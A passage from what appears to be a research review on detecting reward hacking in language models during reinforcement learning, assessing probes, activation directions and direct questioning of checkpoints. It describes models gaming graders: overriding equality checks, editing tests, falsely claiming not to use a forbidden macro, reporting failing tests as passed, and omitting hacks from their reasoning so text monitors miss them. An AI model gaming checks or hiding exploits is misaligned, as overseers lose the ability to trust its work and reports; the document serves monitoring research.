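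The 5% line is weakly supported. The researchers based it on 50 ordinary coding sessions, of which the method flagged 2, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate above 10%. The descriptions also contain invented details. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* gives their accuracy as about 64% for general topics and 24% for specific quotes or numbers. A more convincing result is that the measured awareness rose and fell as expected when the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from a representation of being tested. They consider the measure useful for comparisons, but not as an estimate of how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

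Recognising a test is also different from recognising an exploit, but two of their examples are closer to the latter. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a forbidden macro and added a variable saying it hadn't. Its reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the descriptions of its activations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. In the other example, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt showed a reward for even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed its activations to represent a penalty instead of the reward, it gave odd numbers more often, which suggests that the unmentioned reward helped determine its answers.

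### Two reasons for silence

A model may represent an exploit without mentioning it in its reasoning, as Opus apparently did with the even numbers. It may also hack without representing the exploit, as Prime Intellect's small model presumably did with "Tuesday". The reasoning omits the exploit in both cases, and behaviour alone may not distinguish them. Llama's answers changed when Turpin and colleagues moved the cue, which shows that it used the cue, but not that it recognised a flaw in the reward.

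If the model represents the exploit without mentioning it, a text monitor will catch it late or not at all, but a probe or a direct question could still reveal it early. Beigi and colleagues found a gap between their checkpoints' reasoning and their answers to direct questions. If the model has not yet recognized the exploit, probing or questioning it will not help. The earliest evidence is then the first few exploits themselves, and a monitor can detect them before behavioural onset only by using a lower threshold than the one that defines onset.

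A model can also start with no apparent intent to exploit and describe an exploit later, as in Beigi and colleagues' AlwaysEqual example. The model explained the exploit at step 140, 100 steps after submitting it. The explanation seems to give 24 steps of warning only because the paper places the behavioural onset near step 164.

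## What do linear probes detect, and is it early in the response or early in training?

A linear probe classifies a model's activations, so it might detect an exploit that the model never mentions in its reasoning. Several research groups have built probes that detect reward hacks almost perfectly, and some describe the signal as early. How much this helps a developer depends on what the probe has learned to distinguish, and on whether the signal appears early in a response or early in training.

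### Building a probe

A researcher starts with labelled examples, say 500 rollouts that contain test cheating and 500 that don't, and runs the model on each one. The researcher records the activations at one layer, either at a single token (often the last) or averaged over many tokens. This gives one vector of a few thousand numbers per rollout.

The choice of token matters because a language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at a token can reflect only the text up to that point. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, swapped activations between a true and a false version of the same statement to see which ones changed the model's true-or-false answer. One group of activations that affected the answer was at the statement's last word and the punctuation after it, where the whole claim is available.

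The simplest probe is the difference between the average vectors of the two classes:

$$d = \mu_{\text{hack}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}$$

A new rollout with activations $x$ gets the score $d \cdot x$, its projection onto the direction $d$. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, fits the weights that best predict the labels. With either method, the probe flags a rollout if its score exceeds a threshold.

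Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first rising with test tampering and the second with the length of the response. Here are six labelled rollouts with their scores from both methods:

| Rollout | Activations | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | (3, 2) | 1 | 14 |
| Hack | (4, 1) | 3 | 17 |
| Hack | (5, 0) | 5 | 20 |
| Honest | (1, 3) | −2 | 7 |
| Honest | (2, 5) | −3 | 13 |
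| Honest | (3, 1) | 2 | 13 |

The hacks average (4, 1) and the honest rollouts average (2, 3). The difference, (2, −2), points the same way as (1, −1), so the score is the first number minus the second. A threshold of 0 catches all three hacks but also flags an honest rollout. Raising it to 2.5 removes the false positive but misses a hack. AUROC doesn't require a threshold because it compares every hack with every honest rollout. The hack scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

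Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights converges to the direction (4, 1), which leaves the widest gap between the classes. A threshold of 13.5 then separates all six rollouts, giving an AUROC of 1.

Neither direction is (1, 0), which would measure tampering alone. A long hack at (5, 6) from a later checkpoint gets a difference-of-means score of −1, so a threshold of 0 misses it. Logistic regression catches this hack, but it also flags a long honest rollout at (2, 6). Wong and colleagues also found that, in real models, their logistic-regression probes were highly sensitive to response length, which grew during training. They had applied these probes to the last token or to an average over tokens, and they switched to a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

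Marks and Tegmark show that logistic regression can find a direction tilted away from the intended one, even when the two classes differ only in the feature being probed. In their experiments, probes that used the difference between the class means classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and their directions influenced the model's output more.

### What controls can rule out

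A probe with thousands of weights can fit its examples by memorising them. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label and trained probes to predict it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task, naming each word's part of speech, and 71.2% on the random labels. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random labels. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, when the gap is this small, nobody can tell whether the probe found the intended property or something incidental.

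The equivalent for reward hacks is to shuffle the hack and honest labels before fitting the probe. The probe's AUROC on new rollouts should then fall to about 0.5. A much higher value suggests memorisation, perhaps of problems that appear in both the training and test sets.

Shuffling cannot expose the length problem, because it also breaks the link between length and label. To check for it, a researcher can build directions for unrelated concepts, such as verbosity or formality, and see whether they separate hacks just as well. It also helps to compare hacks with honest rollouts on the same problem, as *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did. In one part of its test set, three problems supplied 80% of the successful exploits, so a probe could have scored well overall by detecting those three problems.

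Even when a probe passes these checks, a high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about hacking but does not identify a single "hack direction". *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies whether a model obeys the developer's instructions or the user's when they conflict, and points out that a model producing both outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. In that study, probes built in three ways all separated the outcomes, but the directions from the difference of means and from logistic regression were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.07.

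### Three meanings of "early"

In a 600-token response, a probe's score might pass its threshold at token 150, before the model finishes writing a hack. In a long task with many rounds of editing and testing, the score might rise five rounds before the model first tampers with a test. Over a training run, the average score might rise at step 120, before behavioural onset at step 164.

All three signals are early, but only the last one lets a developer predict that the hack rate will soon rise. The other two could help block a particular hack, but both can appear in a model that already hacks in most of its rollouts.

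### Before the end of a response

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Falcon3) on mixtures of ordinary instructions and reward-hacking examples. The share of hacking examples ranged from 0% to 100%. They passed activations from the last four layers through sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and fitted a logistic regression probe to the output. The probe scores each token, and the average score over tokens and layers determines how the response is classified.

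The researchers trained the probe only on the 0% and 100% versions, but it also worked on the mixtures. They compared its classifications with GPT-4o's judgements of the written answers using the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks caught. For models with any hacking data, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

The timing depended on the model. In Llama the score was high near the start of the reasoning and then declined, whereas in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late when 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning data consisted of hacking examples, and was more even when the share was higher. An early signal in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model will show one.

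The labels in this study weaken the case further. They record which version of the model wrote a text, so an honest answer from the version trained on 100% hacking data counts as a hack. A high score in the first few tokens may therefore identify the fine-tuned model without indicating that the response will cheat. The average score rose with the share of hacking data, but each share was tested on a separately trained model. Because the scores don't follow one model through training, they can't be used to calculate a lead time.

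Jiang and colleagues instead labelled each response by what the model did. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, mostly under prompts that told it to pass the tests by any means necessary. A probe trained on complete responses reached an AUROC of 0.987. Given only the first 75% of the final turn, the probe reached 0.949. Given the first 25%, it reached 0.716 on problems where the model could not edit the tests.

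The model may already have written much of the hack by the 75% mark, so the paper says that these results do not show the hack can be detected before it begins. On finished responses, a classifier using 22 simple features of the code and tests reached 0.985, almost the same as the probe, although combining activations with file features gave 0.997.

### Before the hack within a task

A direction built without examples of hacking cannot be merely a detector of finished hacks. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built such a direction from 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, that went well or badly. They subtracted the average activations for the stories that went well from the average for those that went badly to get a "going badly" direction. As a check, they told models that a fix had failed the tests for the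 Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. The score along this direction rose with N, levelling off at around 10 failures, but did not rise comparably with M.

They then examined Qwen3.6-27B on ImpossibleBench, where contradictory tests make it impossible to pass honestly. They compared 48 runs in which the model cheated with 48 in which it did not, measuring the score as a percentage of the activation vector's length. Over the ten turns before the first tampering, the score rose from 3.8% to 6.1% in the cheating runs, but by only 0.2 percentage points over the matching period in the others. The two groups separated about five turns before the tampering.

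This rise predicts cheating only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.77. No fixed level works as an alarm, because 73% of the non-cheating runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The calculation also aligns the runs by the turn when the hack occurred, information a live monitor would not have in advance.

The researchers tested whether the direction influences behaviour by steering, which means adding or subtracting multiples of it while the model worked. On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting a quarter of the activation vector's length along this direction cut the rate to 39%. The same amount of a random direction did not change the rate, while a "nostalgia" direction lowered it to 83% and a "desperation" direction to 64%. On a second task, adding the "going badly" direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

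Doubling the subtraction on the first task eliminated cheating, but for a bad reason: in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported failing tests as passed. Even the moderate subtraction was about ten times the natural rise before a hack, so the direction probably accounts for only part of ordinary cheating. The pattern was also weaker in Gemma-4-31B, and in GPT-OSS-20B honest failures scored as high as hacks.

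In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) looked at the reasoning immediately before a hack. They used 103 long runs of Qwen3.5-27B, 42 of which contained a successful hack, and built a direction by contrasting passages about hacking with passages in which the model declined to hack. Both kinds of passage tend to come shortly before the model acts. A probe that compared hacking with all other reasoning would therefore partly detect that some action was coming, a likely confound that this contrast removes.

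Brief peaks in the score predicted a hacking edit better than the score's average over the same stretch of reasoning. However, some of that reasoning already states the plan, so a person reading the chain of thought might notice it just as early. Both studies also used models that had finished training. Their results support using the scores to warn of a hack before it happens within a task, but don't show whether the scores would rise across checkpoints before hacking became frequent.

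### Before the hack rate rises

Wu and Tang (2026) followed a direction through reinforcement learning in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, which reports the experiments from *From Rebound to Remedy* under a new title. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about topics other than programming. In one pair, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything in order to raise a score, and the second describes fixing the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs, at the last token in layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network, and used the result as the "shortcut" direction. It ranked the two sentences correctly in all 20 remaining pairs.

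When the models could edit their tests, their average score along the shortcut direction rose substantially and closely tracked the hack rate. The score stayed flat in matching runs without that access. Hacks also tended to score clearly higher than other rollouts, correct or incorrect. Scores along the directions for deception and evaluation awareness tracked hacking less consistently.

The score tracks the hack rate, which is good evidence that the direction detects hacks. But Wu and Tang do not report that the score rose during the mostly honest phase, before successful hacks took over from about step 25, as it would have had to do to warn of them.

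It is also unclear which token they scored. In their analysis, they refer to each rollout's activations, but when they describe using the score in training, they refer to the last token of the prompt. All 16 rollouts from one prompt share that token and everything before it, so a checkpoint would compute identical activations there for all of them. The training method compares scores within such a group, so identical scores would have no effect. Yet the method cut one model's hack rate from 99.9% to 24.9%, so the score presumably depends on text the model has written, perhaps including the hack itself.

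A much smaller experiment illustrates how much the choice of token matters. One researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic, with a checker that also accepted the wrong answer produced by treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this exploit unaided. The researcher therefore printed the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, added a worked example that copied it, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms. The hack rate then rose from 0% to 100% in about five steps. Various detectors performed as follows:

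| What the detector used | Result |
|---|---|
| Activations averaged over the generated tokens | AUROC 0.998 |
| Activations at the first few generated tokens | AUROC 0.996 |
| Activations at the last prompt token | AUROC 0.565 |
| Activations, with shuffled labels | AUROC 0.54 |
| Size of the answer | AUROC 0.98 |
| Match between the answer and the hint | 100% correct |

The shuffled labels suggest the probe had learned something real. But the hack was only a few tokens long, so the first few generated tokens already contained it, and a simple string match did better than the probe. The researcher then tried to produce a subtler hack by requiring at least four lines of working. This hack never became established, and the model instead got better at honest arithmetic, with accuracy rising from 78% to 91%.

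The AUROC of 0.565 at the last prompt token does not rule out an internal sign of the hack before the model began writing. Suppose every prompt gave a 30% chance of a hack, and the activations encoded that chance exactly. The activations would look the same before a hack as before an honest answer, so a probe could not predict individual hacks and its AUROC would be 0.5. If the chance had grown from 1% to 30% over training, comparing checkpoints could still reveal the growth. This experiment could hardly have tested that, since the whole rise took five steps in a single run of one small model.

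*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studies a different problem, in which models become broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. It comes closer to the right test because it compares the timing of internal and behavioural changes within training runs, and it includes harmless runs to measure false alarms. The researchers monitored shifts in activations at 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs that they had not used to build the monitor. In 20 of the 24 dangerous runs, the alarm went off at or before the point where behaviour crossed their threshold. Some of those alarms may therefore have given no advance warning, and the models learned from fixed examples, without a reward to exploit.

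### Why probes trained on hacks tend to follow them

A developer watching a training run would normally plot the average probe score at each checkpoint. If $h$ is the hack rate, that average is

$$\bar{s} = h\,m_H + (1-h)\,m_N$$

where $m_H$ is the average score of hacks and $m_N$ that of all other rollouts. In the two-number example, the difference of means gives $m_H = 3$ and $m_N = -1$. If those values stay fixed, the average is −0.96 at a hack rate of 1% and reaches 0 at exactly 25%. An alarm set at 0 would therefore go off at Beigi and colleagues' 25% criterion for behavioural onset, with no lead. A lower threshold would give an earlier alarm, but so would a lower threshold on the hack rate.

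The alarm can give earlier warning than a count of hacks only if $m_N$ rises first, meaning that rollouts without a hack start to score higher. But $m_N$ can also rise for reasons unrelated to hacking. In the example, if every response became one unit shorter, $m_N$ would rise from −1 to 0 and set off the alarm even if there were no hacks.

Training on completed hacks makes a useful rise in $m_N$ less likely. The labels put everything short of a successful hack in the honest class, including plans and failed attempts, so the probe learns to give them low scores. Jiang and colleagues measured this effect by training the same probes on either attempted or successful exploits, using problems where the model could edit the tests:

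| Activations the probe reads | Trained on attempts, detecting attempts | Trained on successes, detecting successes | Trained on successes, detecting attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages and last tokens | 0.962 | 0.987 | 0.303 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.650 |
| A second reading of the finished files | 0.998 | 0.927 | 0.133 |

An AUROC below 0.5 in the last column means the probe usually scored attempted cheating lower than honest work. Fewer than 3% of the attempts in this part of the training data succeeded, so nearly all of the tampering there was labeled honest. On problems whose tests the model could not edit, most attempts succeeded, and the gap was much smaller.

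The same thing could happen in a training run like Wu and Tang's. A probe trained on successful hacks from step 100 might have scored the early, failed attempts to rewrite the tests as more honest than real solutions, and so missed them when there was most to detect. Training the probe on all attempts, whether or not they succeeded, would avoid this. But a developer can find rewritten tests by reading the output, so the probe would have to be more useful than a count of attempts.

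Another option is to show every checkpoint the same text. The share of hacks in the input then stays constant, so any change in the score must come from the model's weights. Beigi and colleagues, who also work with activation vectors, ask each checkpoint about the same solutions. The score from the written answers passes its threshold near step 124, about 40 steps before behavioural onset.

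## Does a model recognise an exploit before it uses it often?

The 40-step lead comes from the most direct test of this question so far, which Beigi and colleagues published in June 2026. They argue that training on a flawed harness teaches a model an ability they call PRIME, short for proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation. A model with this ability can judge whether a program does its task, predict whether the harness will accept it, and explain how a wrong program passes.

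### Three abilities and three ways to measure them

In the AlwaysEqual example, a model shows correctness self-assessment if it gives a verdict on whether the program sorts the list. It shows proxy recognition if it predicts that a limited set of tests would accept the object, and exploit reasoning if it explains that the object overrides Python's equality check and so passes every comparison.

Beigi and colleagues look for each ability in the chain of thought, in answers to direct questions, and in activations. For the chain of thought, two judge models (GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) read what the model writes while solving problems and score each ability from 0 to 5. For direct questioning, the researchers show every checkpoint the same tasks and finished solutions, without any test results, and ask one question per ability. The same judges score the answers. In an audit of 600 examples,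 where a score of 4 or more counted as a yes, the two judges agreed on 94% of labels, and people agreed with them on 92%.

The joint score combines the three answers about a fixed set $D$ of solutions that are known hacks:

$$\Phi_t = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[C_{i,t}\ge 4,\; P_{i,t}\ge 4,\; E_{i,t}\ge 4\right]$$

Here $C$, $P$ and $E$ are the scores for correctness, proxy recognition and exploit reasoning at step $t$, and the bracket equals 1 if all three are at least 4 and 0 otherwise. $\Phi$ is the share of hacks in $D$ that meet this threshold. If $D$ contained 100 hacks and a checkpoint met the threshold on 35 of them, $\Phi$ would be 0.35.

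The third measurement reads activations just before the checkpoint starts its answer. At step 200, the researchers used the judges' scores to sort examples into high and low for each ability $k$, and found a direction $v_k$ at each layer that separated the two groups. They then froze these directions and applied them to every other checkpoint. Apart from scaling, the projection is

$$s_{k,t}(x) = v_k \cdot a_t(x)$$

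where $a_t(x)$ is the activation vector of checkpoint $t$ on input $x$.

At their best layers, the directions separated new high and low examples with an AUROC of 0.86 for correctness, 0.90 for proxy recognition and 0.85 for exploit reasoning. These values fell only slightly, to between 0.81 and 0.86, on a family of exploits left out of the fitting. With shuffled labels, performance was near chance. The directions therefore seem to have captured more than the wording of one exploit.

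### The order of onsets

The abilities appeared in the same order in the activations and in the answers, and all of them came before frequent hacking:

| Ability | Onset in activations (step) | Onset in direct answers (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began near step 164. Exploit reasoning, the ability most specific to hacking, thus came about 60 steps earlier.

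The joint score passed 0.35 near step 124, which gives the headline lead of 40 steps. Beigi and colleagues call that threshold descriptive and say that nearby values preserve the order of events. But the length of the lead depends on the threshold, since on their curves the score is 0.55 about 20 steps before sustained hacking and 0.15 more than 60 steps before it. A developer couldn't choose 0.15 to get more notice, because the paper gives it as the baseline for honest behaviour.

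Averaging over runs can distort an onset, but it would take an enormous spread between runs to produce the joint score's 40-step lead. If each run again jumped straight to its final levels at a different step, with the joint score rising to about 0.77 and the hack rate to about 0.65 at the same time, the average hack rate would reach 0.25 once 38% of runs had jumped. The average joint score would reach 0.35 once 45% had jumped if it started from zero, or 32% if it started from 0.15. Averaging could therefore have made the score look slightly late or slightly early.

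Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five real runs to predict the median of five more runs of the same recipe, and the prediction was off by 24% on average. For an onset at step 164, that error would be about 39 steps, almost as long as the 40-step lead. The lead could still be stable within each run if the joint score and the hack rate speed up and slow down together. But Beigi and colleagues' appendices don't give the number of seeds or the range of leads across runs, so a developer can't tell whether to expect 40 steps of notice or anything between zero and 80.

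### Comparing checkpoints with the same hack rate

A rising score is useful only if it adds something to the hack rate. To test this, Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before onset, grouped them by current hack rate and joint score, and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Current hack rate | Low joint score | Middle joint score | High joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
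| 5% to 15% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 15% to 30% | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

In every row, a higher joint score goes with more hacking later. The top row is the most impressive because all of its checkpoints look safe to someone counting hacks. Those with a high score reached a hack rate of 37% in 20 steps, which is higher than the rate reached by low-scoring checkpoints that were already hacking in 15% to 30% of rollouts.

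This is the best evidence in the study, although training time could explain part of the result. The joint score and the hack rate both rise during training, so the high-scoring checkpoints in the top row probably come from later steps than the low-scoring ones. If most runs start hacking at around the same point, the step number alone would distinguish a checkpoint at step 30 from one at step 145. The row also groups checkpoints with no hacks together with checkpoints that hack as much as 4.9% of the time, and the latter are presumably more likely to have a high score. Comparing checkpoints at the same step, with the same recent trend in hacking, would remove most of this doubt.

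Even from a starting rate of 5%, reaching 37% means the odds of hacking grew about elevenfold in 20 steps. On the averaged curve, the odds only doubled between steps 164 and 180, so some individual runs must have climbed very steeply. The joint score may have been good at finding those runs just before they climbed. But the 200 checkpoints are split among nine cells, and neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are far from independent, so the 37% figure could come from only a few runs.

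### What happened when the reward changed

If the joint score measures an inclination to hack, it should fall when hacking stops. Beigi and colleagues tested this with the checkpoint at about step 180, which hacked in 40% of rollouts. They copied it and continued its training under different rewards, without telling the model that the rewards had changed.

Under the gold reward, the hack rate dropped to 3%, but the joint score fell only from 0.74 at the switch to 0.71 at the end of the comparison. Under a harness that blocked all three known exploits, the score ended at 0.73. An alarm set at 0.35 would have stayed on throughout both branches, although the model had largely stopped hacking in the first and could no longer earn reward from the known exploits in the second.

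The model could still explain the exploits but had stopped using them, so the joint score measures ability more than inclination. The alarm would still have been partly right, because hacking came back within 22 steps once the researchers restored the flawed harness. It would have been a fair warning of what the model might do with a new loophole, but it would have poorly predicted the model's behaviour under the current reward.

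It is harder to say how much of the fast return came from retained understanding, because some hacks remained for training to reinforce. If the odds of hacking had grown at the rate seen just after the original onset, the hack rate would have taken about 55 steps to rise from 3% to 25%, compared with 164 in the original run. The remaining hacks can therefore account for most of the reduction in steps, but not for the difference between 55 and 22. Retained understanding could explain that difference. Another possible explanation is that averaging runs with different onsets makes the original rise look slower than it was in any single run, whereas the restored runs all began from the same checkpoint.

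In three other branches, only one exploit still earned a reward, and it came to make up 85% to 91% of all hacks. The model's answers about the surviving exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit rose. This shows a lead for individual exploits as well as for hacking in general, though the lead was much shorter and the model had already been hacking for some time.

The last branch replaced the reward with random numbers. Over 70 steps the joint score fell from 0.74 towards 0.15, and hack-like outputs fell to between 4% and 7%. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the ability fades unless the reward is coherent. But training on noise could also make a model worse at answering any question, and testing it on unrelated coding questions would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

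### Removing the directions

The activation directions causally affect hacking. When the researchers removed all three from the model's activations as it worked, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions, directions fitted to shuffled labels, or directions for coding success had a smaller effect. Removing the three directions barely changed the model's coding accuracy in a test without any evaluator (from 0.61 to 0.59), while removing the coding-success directions cut it to 0.44. Adding the PRIME directions raised the hack rate.

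The intervention didn't turn hacks into honest solutions. Ordinary failures increased, and the model also wrote fewer programs that passed the flawed tests but only some of the full tests. Beigi and colleagues therefore present the intervention as evidence that the directions are involved in behaviour that depends on the evaluator, and don't recommend it as a remedy.

The experiment doesn't show whether the directions contribute to the start of hacking, which matters for early warning. They come from step 200, when the model was already hacking often, and by then a model can rely on a representation that had nothing to do with how the hacking started. Removing the directions during training, from about step 100, and checking whether hacking started later would test the causal claim much more directly.

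### How early are the activations really?

These directions could not have been used to raise an alarm at step 22, 43 or 96, because they did not exist until step 200. A developer might be able to reuse directions from an earlier run, and the good results on left-out exploit families make this plausible. Testing it would require a new run, preferably with a different model or environment, and a threshold chosen beforehand.

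*From Rebound to Remedy* avoided this problem by building its shortcut direction from general sentences before any reinforcement learning. The direction still separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for verbosity, formality and code style. But the paper doesn't report that this signal rose before the hack rate did. A direction for awareness of being evaluated, which is closer to proxy recognition, rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed largely flat in Llama, although both models learned to hack.

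Beigi and colleagues' activation signal also adds very little warning time, since it comes only 4 to 7 steps before the direct answers. The two measurements use different scales, so a small change in either threshold could reverse the order. They agree partly because the researchers fitted the directions to predict how the judges would score an answer, and read them just before the model wrote that answer. A developer who can ask the model the question would find it simpler to read the reply.

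### What a good answer demonstrates

The direct questions need no fitting, so a developer could use them during a run. But they require a collection of hacks. Beigi and colleagues planted exploits and used the gold reward to select the hacks that resulted. A developer who already had such a collection would normally repair the harness. The method would be far more useful if answers about old exploits predicted the onset of a new one, but the study doesn't test this.

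The scoring rules also make it unclear what the early onsets mean. For correctness self-assessment, the judges give a 4 for a clear verdict on whether the solution does the task, even if the verdict is wrong, and they are told to ignore test results. A checkpoint that confidently declared the AlwaysEqual object a correct sorting function could therefore score well. Proxy recognition also rewards a specific prediction about the tests, whether or not it is accurate.

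The researchers also classified the stance of the model's reasoning towards a fixed set of hacks. At step 40, 82% of the reasoning treated the hack as a correct solution and 11% acknowledged that it was wrong. By step 200, those shares had changed to 14% and 74%. Correctness self-assessment had its onset earlier, at step 27, which suggests that what the model had learned by then was mostly not that the hacks were wrong.

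Exploit reasoning is more convincing, because a high score requires a specific explanation of how the solution passes the tests while failing the task. It first appears at step 103, the earliest point at which the model's direct answers are good evidence that it recognises the exploit. The order in which the three abilities appear is less informative. Judging a program is easier than explaining how it passes tests it should fail, so a model that was gradually getting better at discussing code could produce the same order.

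The question also helps the model, because asking how a solution might pass a limited evaluator and fail the real task gives away most of the idea behind a reward exploit. A good answer shows that the model can find the mechanism once someone has suggested there may be one, but not that it thinks about the mechanism when it writes its own programs.

### Evidence from a similar experiment

There seems to be no published replication of the PRIME study. The closest independent work is *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), which used the same three exploits, competitive programming problems and GRPO on four open models, including two Qwen2.5 coding models.

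Before any reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen model answered six multiple-choice questions about the exploits, each sampled 48 times, and identified all three exploits as reward hacks. This was a much easier test than explaining an exploit unaided, because each question had only two options and one of them described how the exploit worked. Still, the result suggests that the joint score in Beigi and colleagues' runs may have risen partly because the model became better at expressing knowledge it had from the start.

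The model's answers also depended on whether the question was about its own actions. Hu and colleagues found that the model called ending the program early a hack when asked about a submission in general, but when asked whether it would be a hack to do this itself, some answers described the trick as a way to prevent reward hacking. Such answers became more common after the model was trained to exploit the harness under a prompt that condemned hacking. Beigi and colleagues ask about "a submitted solution" without saying who wrote it, so their score could stay high even if a model excuses the same trick in its own work.

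The two studies give fairly similar estimates of how much the chain of thought leaves out, at least for Qwen. Beigi and colleagues found that 32.7% of the exploit reasoning revealed by direct questions was missing from the chain of thought. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their confirmed hacks in their reasoning. The share was nearly 100% for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, so a gap of about one-third probably doesn't hold across models.

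The results differ on whether exploits emerge at all. Beigi and colleagues' model began hacking without being told about the exploits. Hu and colleagues' models learned exploits when the prompt described them, or after fine-tuning on synthetic documents that described them. With reinforcement learning alone, their agents rarely passed even the flawed tests. Hu and colleagues chose especially hard problems and also rewarded the format of the reasoning, so this isn't a failed replication. But the PRIME sequence has yet to appear in a second, independently built environment.

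### Other models and missing negative runs

Beigi and colleagues repeated their training with models of different sizes and families, and report these results at the end of training:

| Model | Joint score | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.48 |

OLMo and Llama base models of similar size ended with joint scores and hack rates close to those of the 7B Qwen model, so high joint scores and frequent hacking occur together in more than one model family. But these final values don't show which came first, and the 40-step lead has been shown only for the 14B model. Llama 3 8B Instruct has the highest joint score in the comparison but the same hack rate as a Qwen model that scored 0.20 lower. Beigi and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training held back some of the hacking.

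The 1.5B model is the closest to a negative run, since it hardly hacked and its score ended well below 0.35. This result and the honest baseline of 0.15 are mildly reassuring about false alarms, but the case is an easy one because a small model may be bad at both explaining and writing exploits. A harder test is a capable model that understands the exploits but does not use them. Golechha and colleagues trained two GPT-OSS models that knew about the hacks but did not learn to use them. When the prompt also described the hacks, both models did learn to use them. Questioning these models before training would have given much the same answers in both situations.

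The study also claims that the joint score gives early warning of misbehaviour well outside coding. Across checkpoints, the score explained 77% of the variation in harmful or deceptive answers to general questions, and it rose about 45 steps before the rate of those answers did. But two quantities that both rise during training often correlate strongly, and the evidence on timing has the same weaknesses here as it does for the score's lead over hacking. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, the link between hacking and wider misalignment was inconsistent. GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack from prompted hints with very little increase in misalignment, while the synthetic documents alone made both it and Olmo 32B more misaligned before reinforcement learning began.

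### Can an exploit spread without recognition?

Beigi and colleagues point out that frequent hacking appeared only in models that had also developed a substantial joint score, which would fit with recognition coming first. Other experiments with smaller models complicate this idea. For example, Prime Intellect's small model began using its hidden bonus words even though there was nothing for it to recognise.

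Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, provide a stronger example, with a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model trained against language-model judges. Some of these judges accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, the researchers calculated its exposure before training:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

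$N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat p$ is how often the starting model produces the pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge accepts the pattern as correct. If a pattern appears in 2% of 256 responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is about 3 undeserved rewards per step.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure. Using the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right pattern in only six. Time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as it would be if a pattern took off after earning a certain number of rewards. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions for ten further runs before training them. They predicted the right pattern in nine, and its onset fell within the predicted window in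 all nine. This is a considerably harder test than that of Beigi and colleagues, who chose their 0.35 threshold after seeing the finished curves.

The researchers first had to fine-tune the model on these patterns because it almost never produced them naturally. Without that fine-tuning, no exploit became common within 300 steps. This suggests another possible explanation for Beigi and colleagues' 1.5B result. An AlwaysEqual object takes several lines of working code, and a weak model may hardly ever write one. Training would then have little to reinforce, even if the model recognised that the harness could be exploited. This doesn't rule out recognition in Lyu and colleagues' model, but they didn't need to measure it to make their forecasts.

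In Beigi and colleagues' table, some checkpoints hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts while their joint score was still low, indicating little recognition. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model must understand an exploit before using it regularly. Twenty steps later, these checkpoints hacked in only 25% of rollouts, compared with 63% for those that started in the same range with a high score. If that difference remains when checkpoints are compared at the same training step, recognition may have less to do with how an exploit starts than with how quickly it becomes common.

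## Does the local learning coefficient announce a change of policy or only record it?

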